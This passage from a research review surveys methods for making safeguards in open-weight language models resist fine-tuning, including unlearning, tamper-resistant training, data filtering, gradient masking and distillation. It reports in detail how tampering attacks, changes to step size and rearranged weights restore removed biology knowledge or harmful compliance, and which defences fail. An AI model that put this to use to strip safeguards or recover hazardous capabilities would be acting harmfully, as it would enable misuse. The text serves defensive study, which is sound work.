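Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. Scores fell by at least three points in 30 of the 126 combinations and rose by at least that much in 55. On average, the repair recovered 81% of the lost performance and kept 73% of the incidental gains and 97% of the accuracy on the new task. Averaging the old and new weights recovered 76% of the losses but kept only 56% of the incidental gains. The repair also restored safety behaviour that benign fine-tuning had weakened, although it used no safety data.

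*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small side network that corrects the model's final activations. A gate turns the correction on for general questions and off for questions in the model's specialist field. A separate generator produces the side network from a record of how fine-tuning changed the model's activations, so each new model needs no further training. On specialist fields the generator had not trained on, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' specialist score.

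Neither result shows that the damaged model still contained the lost abilities, because Abro and Tahir put back part of the original weights, and Tang and colleagues' generator learned from side networks trained on general questions and answers. Restoring refusals with a few safety examples is better evidence that a model retains what it seems to have lost, because the examples add so little new information.

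### A pull towards the old state, or forgetting of the new one

If a model is pulled towards its old state, later training should restore the original behaviour specifically. If the model is only forgetting the new behaviour, that behaviour should weaken, but one other than the original could replace it. Tests on edited facts can distinguish these explanations because each fact has a known original answer.

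Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL attribute Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple instead of Microsoft. The edit raised the probability of "Apple" to 99%. After two epochs of unrelated fine-tuning, "Apple" had dropped out of the top three answers, but "Microsoft" had not returned. The leading answers were Intel (25%) and Nokia (15%). Fine-tuning usually replaced their ROME edits with a related word. In a similar example from Cheng and colleagues, an edit changed a man's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. In another of their examples, though, the original answer came back.

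Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the old fact, but Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that the old facts are often still there. They searched for a single set of weights in the edited layer whose removal would undo many different edits. On GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of that layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer for 82% of ROME edits not used in the search. Across three models and both ROME and MEMIT, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. They attribute this to the edit adding a signal so strong that later layers attend to it instead of the original fact. An old answer can therefore remain in the network even if it doesn't return when fine-tuning disrupts the edit.

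Safety training is harder to classify. Benign fine-tuning data usually consist of requests followed by helpful answers, so they train the model to comply. This new learning could explain the rise in the compliance score that Guo and colleagues measured, even if the model was not reverting to its pretrained behaviour and had forgotten little about how to refuse.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a more direct test of the pull. The researchers trained fine-tuned models further on about 728 million tokens of benign conversations. The models' rates of misaligned behaviour stayed near their levels at the end of post-training and did not return to their levels at the end of pretraining. This counts against elasticity as a general law, although the test measured broad tendencies rather than refusals, which seem to be more fragile.

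Even when behaviour reverts, the model may not return to its old state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes models fine-tuned on positive film reviews and then trained in the opposite direction until their scores matched the original model's. The retrained models still gave the positive reviews a higher probability than the original model did. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −3.000 for the original model, −2.893 with 128 steps of the first fine-tuning, and −2.874 with 1,024. Models with more of this earlier training also relearned the positive style faster, so reversion can hide a fine-tuned behaviour just as fine-tuning hides a pretrained one.

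Researchers could test whether elasticity or forgetting causes reversion by fine-tuning models that differ only in the amount of pretraining, then training them further on data that favour neither the old behaviour nor the new. If elasticity is the cause, the models with more pretraining would return to the old behaviour faster. Forgetting would instead make the models drift in no particular direction, in which case a developer might preserve the new behaviour by mixing some of the original fine-tuning examples into later training.

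## Training models to resist relearning

If removed knowledge tends to return when training continues, a developer can try to make its return as slow as possible. Researchers measure this by recovery time. Let θ₀ be the weights that the developer releases and θₜ the weights after t updates of someone else's training. Then

T = min { t : L(θₜ) < ε },

where L is the loss on the removed task and ε is the level at which the capability counts as restored. Recovery time is therefore the first update at which the loss falls below the threshold. It depends on how someone trains the model as well as on the model itself, because the path from θ₀ varies with the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates), the dataset and the step size.

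Changing only the step size used in retraining can reverse a conclusion about whether a method resists relearning. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and counted the updates needed to raise accuracy on WMDP's biology questions above 60%. They tested several methods that might make removal harder to reverse, including representation noising, circuit breaking and tamper-resistant training (TAR). The table shows the average number of updates at four step sizes, relative to the smallest.

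| Model | 1× | 5× | 10× | 30× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| Representation noising | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| Circuit breaking | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| TAR | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

TAR lasted more than 500 updates at the smallest step size but only 66 at two of the larger ones, so testing only the smallest would overstate its resistance. The results also depend on the score at which a model counts as recovered. After 510 updates at the smallest step size, the RMU model scored 55.8% and would have counted as recovered at a threshold of 55%. The TAR model resisted much more strongly, scoring 30.7%.

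A developer releasing weights needs to know the shortest time in which anyone could recover the removed capability. Each test gives an upper bound on that time, so further tests can only lower the estimate. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares claims about durability with the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model likewise needs to specify the attacker's skill, tools and time.

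### Tamper-resistant training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR simulates relearning during training and changes the weights so that the simulated relearning fails. It starts with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, as RMU does, but uses a different vector for each token.

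The second stage has an outer loop of 750 rounds. In each round, an inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 updates, usually on hazardous text. At several points along the way, the program tests the copy on other hazardous text and calculates which change in the weights would make it perform worse. It then applies this change to the original weights, along with another that preserves ordinary abilities, and discards the copy. The outer loop minimises

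λ₁ · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after simulated fine-tuning. L_TR is low when the fine-tuned copy performs badly on hazardous text, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

Computing the exact gradient requires tracing how a small change in θ alters all the simulated updates, which takes too much computation for a large model. TAR instead treats the fine-tuning as if it added a fixed amount to the weights, so the gradient computed at the copy's weights can be applied directly to the original weights.

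The choice of L_TR was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss after fine-tuning, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few simulated updates, but the loss soon fell again. Rewarding high entropy instead, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, kept the loss high throughout the inner loop.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning set-ups, most of them lasting 500 updates. Average accuracy on the biology questions after fine-tuning was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the original model. Without TAR's second stage, which simulates fine-tuning, it was 61.6%, so that stage accounted for most of the resistance. Training on economics texts raised the economics score by five points and the hazardous biology score by only two, so the model could still learn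 harmless material. But removing a hazardous subject with TAR also lowered general knowledge scores, by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects removed.

### Acting on activations or gradients

TAR's loss specifies a result but not the internal changes that should produce it. Other methods target the model's activations directly. Representation noising trains the model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise at every layer. Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, makes the activations on harmful inputs perpendicular to the original ones, so that later layers no longer receive the patterns that led to harmful answers.

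Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but it simulates an attack by disturbing them during training in ways that encourage harmful behaviour. The model learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. TAR's simulated attack changes the weights instead, which is closer to what happens in relearning.

Distorting activations doesn't necessarily make relearning slow. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. Its magnitude is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, so suppressing an answer can strengthen the gradient that would restore it. For the gradient as a whole, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* that the part affecting the forbidden capability limits the gain from one small update, and that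 ordinary unlearning leaves this part unconstrained.

Their method, published in September 2026, tries to block that part of the gradient. The MLPs in Llama and Qwen models contain gates, each of which computes a number u from its input h and outputs

φ(u) = u / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The gradient for the gate's weights is c · φ′(u) · h, where φ′ is the slope of φ and c accounts for the rest of the calculation. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, but its size is about 0.0004 at u = −10. A gate with a very negative u therefore hardly learns.

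Li and colleagues first fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text and record the gates in which u rises most. They then return to the original weights and train the model to keep u below a negative threshold in those gates. Other terms in the loss suppress forbidden answers and preserve normal performance. Unlike TAR, this method doesn't simulate an attack in every round, but it relies on later fine-tuning using many of the same gates.

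In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the average size of the slope in the selected gates fell by only 23% on text that the defence had never seen, so the gates were far from fully closed off. The defence also did little better than RMU. After 125 updates of fine-tuning on hazardous biology, a 7-billion-weight model scored 34.1% with the defence, 34.8% with RMU and 65.4% with no protection. Rosati and colleagues, however, found that an RMU version of Llama recovered within about 40 updates at a similar step size. The models differed, but Li and colleagues' fine-tuning was probably too weak to distinguish good defences from poor ones.

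The researchers also tried to stop models from learning previously unseen facts about invented authors. When the defender and the attacker used different facts about the same authors, gradient sealing gave a 9-billion-weight Qwen model no protection by the fifth pass through the data. The protected model scored 92.9% for reproducing the answers, compared with 90.9% for the unprotected model. In a smaller Qwen model, the method's advantage over other defences narrowed as training continued.

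### Durability tests

Qi and colleagues repeated the original tests of TAR and representation noising on the models their developers had released. They ran each test five times, changing only the random order of the fine-tuning examples. The TAR paper had reported that two of three fine-tuning set-ups recovered none of the biology knowledge and the third recovered only part of it. In the new runs, the best result for each set-up exceeded 60% accuracy, close to that of the original model. Representation noising also failed in some runs, leaving the model about as harmful as one without the defence.

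Tamirisa and colleagues later traced part of the discrepancy to a software fault that had limited the test orders to ones the model had already encountered in the inner loop. After they corrected it, resistance was still consistent for 500 updates but varied from run to run at 1,000. *Representation Noising* (2024) had already reported a similar sensitivity. At the same step size, the defence held for three passes through the data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another.

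The tests of hidden knowledge were equally discouraging. Fine-tuning a TAR model on biology text that its developers had wanted it to retain restored much of its accuracy on the hazardous questions. Just 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour that representation noising had suppressed. In an earlier version of TAR, changing only the question format raised accuracy from chance to over 45%.

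Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which originally scored 70% on the biology questions. They tried six ways of altering each model's activations or weights. The most successful one for each model raised accuracy from 26% to 57% with RMU, from 32% to 64% with RMU plus latent adversarial training, from 29% to 65% with representation noising, and from 26% to 66% with circuit breaking. They also found that 16 updates could undo leading unlearning methods.

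TAR was the exception, with accuracy rising only from 28% to 36%. But the TAR model lost most of its ability to hold a conversation, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a standard test where the original scored 7.8. Its resistance may partly reflect this general damage. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by counting an attack as successful only if the model's general knowledge score falls by no more than 10%.

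Hossain and colleagues tested whether 21 models still refused harmful requests after nine tampering attacks, searching over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. The models included versions of Llama protected by TAR, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An August 2026 review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, concludes that dozens of training updates are consistently enough to undo leading unlearning and safety fine-tuning methods. According to the review, independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred updates at most, while developers have reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Some of that gap comes from the different units, because 10,000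 examples make only about 300 updates if each update uses 32. Even so, the independent results are far weaker than the developers' claims suggest.

### Why the resistance doesn't generalise

The main cause is the narrow range of simulated attacks. TAR minimises a loss averaged over the fine-tuning runs in its inner loop, while a real attacker can choose whichever attack works best. The loss does not reward resistance to kinds of training that the inner loop never includes. Casper and colleagues make the same criticism of latent adversarial training and several other defences.

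Tamirisa and colleagues' own experiments support this explanation. One type of fine-tuning restored biology accuracy to 58.7% when they left it out of the inner loop, but only to 29.7% when they included it. Including it also improved average resistance to the other attacks. Developers can therefore repair a weakness this way, but only after they find it.

Qi and colleagues found a more specific reason for some of TAR's failures. Fine-tuning a TAR model produced extremely large gradients in the first few updates, and the researchers suspect the resulting jumps in the weights damaged the model. When they kept the early updates stable, fine-tuning reliably restored the hazardous knowledge. In this case, the outer loop seems to have exploited a weakness in the simulated runs and left the knowledge in the weights.

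Simulating a wider range of attacks might help, but it would take a lot of compute, since TAR already runs about 48,000 simulated updates in its 750 rounds. Casper and colleagues also suggest that there may be fundamental limits to removing knowledge after pretraining. They propose studying models that never learned the knowledge, because developers had filtered it out of the training data, to design better training objectives.

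### The case for imperfect resistance

Defenders of these methods reply that a safeguard can be useful even if a determined person can remove it. Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR makes misuse harder at first, but they acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around it and present it as a supplement to other measures. Qi and colleagues agree that such methods may make misuse harder in some cases, and that preventing users from removing safeguards by accident would be real progress.

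Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of training updates may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining suitable training data could be a larger obstacle, but they consider this uncertain. Delaying relearning by a few hundred updates is therefore more likely to prevent accidental relearning than to stop someone with a serious interest in a weapon.

Rosati and colleagues argue mathematically for a different kind of resistance, based on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight changes. Suppose the loss is ½Lw² for a single weight w, where L is the curvature. Gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηL at each update, so w grows without limit if the step size η exceeds 2/L. If L is a million, η has to be below 0.000002. With η at half that limit, gradient descent would need about 2.3 million updates to remove 90% of the error in another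 weight with a curvature of 1.

The SpecDef method raises curvature without changing what the model computes. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor such as 10,000 and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. Benchmark scores changed by no more than about one point. But when its developers tried to restore biology knowledge to an unlearned Llama model protected with SpecDef, training ruined the model within about 13 updates at every step size they tried.

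Rosati and colleagues prove that a larger singular value raises a lower limit on the loss's greatest curvature, provided that the relevant matrices are suitably aligned. They then use standard formulas for smooth losses, in which the number of updates grows with curvature. These formulas give a number of updates that is enough in the worst case, so they don't guarantee a minimum recovery time for a particular model. SpecDef also obstructs all fine-tuning, even harmless fine-tuning, which would remove one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

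Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their approach. Someone who understands the defence can reduce the model's largest singular value from M to the k-th root of M by making the model k times larger. If M is 10,000, doubling the model's size reduces it to 100. The result covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, so Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef for preventing accidents and conclude that security against a motivated attacker will require a different approach.

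## Keeping a capability out during pretraining

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training start with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. A developer that controls pretraining can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained language models from scratch. Their models withstood far more fine-tuning than unlearned ones do, although later work disputes the reason.

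### Filtering documents

Their full filter had two stages. First, a language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a program searched the training data and kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total. Second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents discarded any of the remaining documents that it rated as hazardous. Because the keyword search had already cleared most documents, running the classifier took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

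The strong filter discards every document that the keyword search flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage with more specialised text. The weak filter differs only in the final stage, where it also used the classifier and removed 5.0% of the documents. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once to reach this total.

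O'Brien and colleagues found that the WMDP biology questions were partly guessable, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. In a second test, they withheld the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer. Models trained on filtered data scored about as well as guessing on this test, and the researchers saw no loss of general knowledge outside biology.

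To restore the knowledge, they fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents for up to 10,000 updates, or about 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, over more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise their hazardous biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This would be expected if a filtered model has no suppressed knowledge for harmless data to bring back.

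O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 updates is not many in absolute terms and, like Casper and colleagues, think obtaining suitable data may be the greater obstacle. Producing the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the questions with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, which is consistent with Shumailov and colleagues' argument about in-context learning. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

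### Confining a capability to removable weights

Filtering depends on identifying hazardous documents accurately. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter had a precision of only 44% when it caught 98% of the hazardous documents. More than half of what it removed was harmless, and the model still trained on the 2% of hazardous documents it missed. Making the filter stricter or looser would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

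Gradient routing avoids this choice by training the model on everything while controlling which weights each text can change. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues used it to try to remove the ability to write about forests and trees from a small model that writes children's stories. They added spare neurons to the network before training. When the model trained on a labelled forest story, they blocked or weakened the gradients so that most of the learning happened in the spare neurons. They then deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

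When the researchers had labelled every forest story, filtering was the most robust method. But when some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and routing more data increased this effect.

Cloud and colleagues explain the advantage by an effect they call absorption. Once the spare neurons have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help to predict the unlabelled ones. This reduces the error on those stories, which weakens the gradients that would build the same knowledge elsewhere. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

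The effect was weaker in a larger model with 700 million weights, where the researchers routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion at first damaged the model generally. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 updates on ordinary text and retrained it on two hazardous documents. After this, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology, but only 0.03 above on ordinary text.

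Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, a newer version of gradient routing, through Anthropic's fellowship programme. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted capability. The original method blocks gradients as they flow back through the network, which also disturbs learning in earlier layers. Selective gradient masking calculates all the gradients normally, then sets some of them to zero before the update, depending on the text's label.

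| Training text | Parts of the model in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unwanted | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled harmless | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The model learns from the harmless texts to work without the reserved weights, so it loses less when the developer sets those weights to zero after training.

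Shilov and colleagues measured how much unwanted knowledge leaks into the rest of the network by training a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the capability to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as bad at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training included only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage fell as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million weights.

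They also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. They then retrained it on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model that had trained on everything. The table compares this recovery time with those of filtered models and a model unlearned with RMU.

| Method | Updates to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
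| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Models trained with the stricter filter or selective gradient masking therefore needed about two-thirds as much biology text to relearn the subject as they would have seen in ordinary training. That is close to learning it from scratch, and it suggests that these methods can at most make relearning about as slow as learning for the first time, so a subject that takes little text to learn will still be quick to relearn.

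Selective gradient masking needs about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Part of its resistance to relearning may come from the model being slightly weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they stopped early, at the same level of general performance. The two models relearned at similar rates in the later stages. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept because their models are too small to answer the WMDP questions meaningfully.

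### Copying outputs into a new network

A developer may already have an unfiltered model and be unable to label its training data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, propose unlearning the capability first and then distilling the result, which means training a second network, the student, to imitate the first one, the teacher. For each token, the student minimises

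L = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the teacher's probability for a possible next token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is zero when the two networks make identical predictions.

The researchers began with an ideal teacher, a 100-million-weight model trained only on English. They then trained a second model, which knew English and Korean, to imitate the teacher in both languages until their outputs almost matched. Judged by its outputs, the second model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. Yet when the researchers retrained it on Korean, it learned much faster than the teacher did. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same teacher, learned Korean at about the teacher's speed. The second and third models behaved alike before retraining, so the difference must come from what the second model's weights still contained.

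In practice no ideal teacher exists, so Lee and colleagues used as teachers models that had unlearned Korean by gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible. Students with fresh weights relearned Korean much more slowly than these teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The students read Korean documents during distillation but learned only from the teacher's predictions about them, which contained little information about Korean. Only the unlearning step requires labels, and it needs them for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

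The student's resistance to retraining depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In a test that removed multiplication and division, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. The uncertainty method left its teacher with 80% and 1.3%, respectively. The RMU teacher's student was easier to retrain than the uncertainty method's student, although still much harder to retrain than its own teacher.

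Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost by damaging the unlearned model and letting it recover by imitating its undamaged self. They set its weights to

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ are the unlearned weights, N is random noise, and α and β control the damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. More damage destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering, with 60% to 80% of the compute for retraining from scratch. The relearning tests lasted only 500 updates, however, and nobody has shown that distilled models would hold up against attacks as long as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

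### No information, but fast learning

Filtering, masking and distillation share the assumption that if a model's weights contain no information about a capability, learning it must take a long time. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this doesn't follow. They measure information by mutual information, which Deeb and Roger also use in their definition of unlearning.

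Their simplest example has one weight, a. The input X is either −1 or 1, the correct answer Y is equal to X, and the model outputs aX. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, the output is always zero, so it reveals nothing about the answer. Since X² = 1, the loss is

L = ½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)².

The slope of the loss at a = 0 is −1. One update with a step size of 1 therefore moves a from 0 to 1, and the model answers every question correctly. The model had no information about the task before this update, but it learned the task in one step because the input already contained the answer and the model only had to start using it.

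Two models can also have the same outputs and lack the same information but learn at very different speeds. Suppose a model with weights a and b outputs abX. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its slopes are (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is zero, but the slope for a is −1, and one update solves the task as before. If both weights are zero, the output is again zero, but so are both slopes, and gradient descent never changes either weight. Rosati and colleagues call this difference a matter of geometry, meaning how the output would change if the weights moved.

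A model can also retain information without relearning noticeably faster. In another of their examples, a model has a single weight that starts at zero. It trains on one harmful example, whose label Y is −1 or 1, and then on many safe examples that pull the weight back towards zero. With a step size of 0.1, the weight is 0.1Y after the harmful example and about 0.0005Y after 50 safe ones. Anyone can still read the harmful label from the weight's sign, but retraining takes practically as long as if the model had never seen the example.

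These examples rule out a guarantee based on information alone. They don't show that filtered models learn quickly in practice, and Rosati and colleagues say that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attack. Filtering can guarantee that the weights are independent of the documents it excludes. But the remaining text may teach the model features useful for the same task, in which case it has less to learn during retraining.

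### A short test of the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues also tested the released *Deep Ignorance* models. Many sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs, and gradient descent learns faster from some than from others. The researchers changed each model's weights in a way that preserved its outputs, then fine-tuned it on the WMDP biology questions for 293 updates. They repeated each run with three random seeds, and the table shows the average final accuracy.

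| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, the change eliminated the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The slowed unfiltered model did worse than the faster filtered one on both sets of questions, reversing their original order. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once researchers account for the choice of weights.

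The held-out results are less clear. The filtered model's disadvantage shrank from about 15 percentage points to 6, but with only 100 held-out questions and three runs, the remaining 6 points could be chance. So could the 3-point gap between the slowed unfiltered model and the filtered model as released.

The short test also measured something different from the original attacks. It trained each model once on 1,172 questions and their answers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens of scientific text and then tested the model on questions it hadn't trained on. The short test also included questions that a model can guess without knowing any biology. The filtered model's 45.3% is almost exactly what it would score by always choosing the longest answer. Some of the improvement during fine-tuning may therefore come from learning how to take the test rather than from recovering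 missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had removed many of the guessable questions for this reason.

Even so, the result weakens the case for *Deep Ignorance* in one respect. Its attacks started from the released weights, but a skilled attacker could change them first. The 10,000 updates are therefore evidence of resistance only to the attacks the researchers tried, and a faster route may exist. But three short runs with plain gradient descent don't show that such a route would restore the missing biology. Testing this would require repeating the long attacks from the changed weights, with the questions that a model can't guess. Until someone does, the evidence still favours filtering over unlearning, particularly as protection against accidental relearning from harmless data, which the short test didn't examine.

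### What general skill can rebuild

A control experiment by Rosati and colleagues indicates how much general pretraining can speed up learning. They measured how many updates BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, needed to learn to tell world news from business news. A model with random weights had not succeeded after 1,000 updates. A pretrained model that had not been trained on the task needed about 75, and one that had learned the task and then unlearned it needed about 250. Classifying news is an easy task, but the result shows that general knowledge of language can let a model learn a task quickly, even without any remnant of earlier training on it.

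The same problem could limit the use of filtering to keep out dangerous capabilities. Cloud and colleagues note that ordinary biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Removing only the weapons texts might leave enough for a capable model to work out the rest, while removing all biology texts would make the model useless for biologists.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, such as the mutations found in a particular virus. They found it much less effective against tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge. A skill such as hacking probably lies between the two, because it uses some specialised facts but also a lot of ordinary programming.

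Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried removing hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion weights. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as it scaled up training after pretraining, although nobody was trying to teach the model to hack. Moonshot traced this to security material in a middle stage of training and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

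Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. In its test, a model receives a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

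The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the released model kept five-sixths of the uncut version's improvement over K3, the previous model. For someone who downloads the weights to break into computers, that large improvement matters more than the 9.5 points Moonshot removed.

Moonshot's comparison can't show whether general programming skill rebuilt most of the missing ability, because K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and the cuts didn't extend to K3's original pretraining. The model could have learned about software flaws during that pretraining, and later coding practice could have taught it to use that knowledge.

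K3 matched leading models on standard benchmarks but was far behind them at exploiting software, which suggests that general skill isn't always enough. One possible explanation, from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, is that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, whose safety filters block advanced hacking requests. If so, K3 resembled Lee and colleagues' students, which imitated a teacher in everything except the capability that its outputs didn't show. K3's weakness at hacking did not last, since the next round of training raised its score from 33.3% to 81% even without the security material.

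## How adaptive controllers compensate for failed actuators

Control engineers usually want a system to compensate for a lost part, and they have worked out exact conditions under which it will. They call the thing they control, such as an aircraft, the plant. A controller is the rule that turns commands and measurements into instructions. An actuator is a part the controller uses to act on the plant, such as a motor or an aileron (a hinged wing surface that makes an aircraft roll). With feedback, the controller chooses its next instruction using measurements of how the plant responds.

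An adaptive controller also changes its own settings while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces this idea through seven decades of research. In one common design, the engineer supplies a reference model, a simulated system that responds to commands as the plant should. The controller adjusts its settings to reduce the error signal, which is the difference between the plant's behaviour and the reference model's.

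### Passive and active fault tolerance

*Fault tolerant controller design for a class of affine nonlinear systems* (Mahdian Zadeh and Ghasemi, 2020) distinguishes passive fault tolerance, which relies on the margin in a fixed design, from active fault tolerance, in which the controller changes its settings or structure after a fault.

An aircraft with three identical control channels can always use the middle of their three signals. If the signals are 4, 4 and 20, the aircraft uses 4, and the faulty channel has no effect. This is passive tolerance, because nothing has to change when the channel fails. Stengel (1990) notes in *Intelligent Failure-Tolerant Control* that a fixed controller tolerates a narrower range of failures than an active one, which adapts. But an active system also needs some passive tolerance to survive until it has finished adapting.

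According to *Robust Adaptive Sliding-Mode Control for Damaged Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2026), a damaged aircraft can often still fly, but a controller designed for the intact aircraft may make it unstable. Some control systems therefore diagnose the fault and switch to a controller designed for it. Adaptive control can work without a diagnosis. For example, Mahdian Zadeh and Ghasemi keep the original controller and insert an adaptive block between it and the damaged system. In their simulation, the system's output returned to the desired path after the actuators lost 35% of their effectiveness.

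### Models of actuator faults

Let v be the controller's command and u what the actuator delivers. One formula covers the standard faults:

u = Λv + d,

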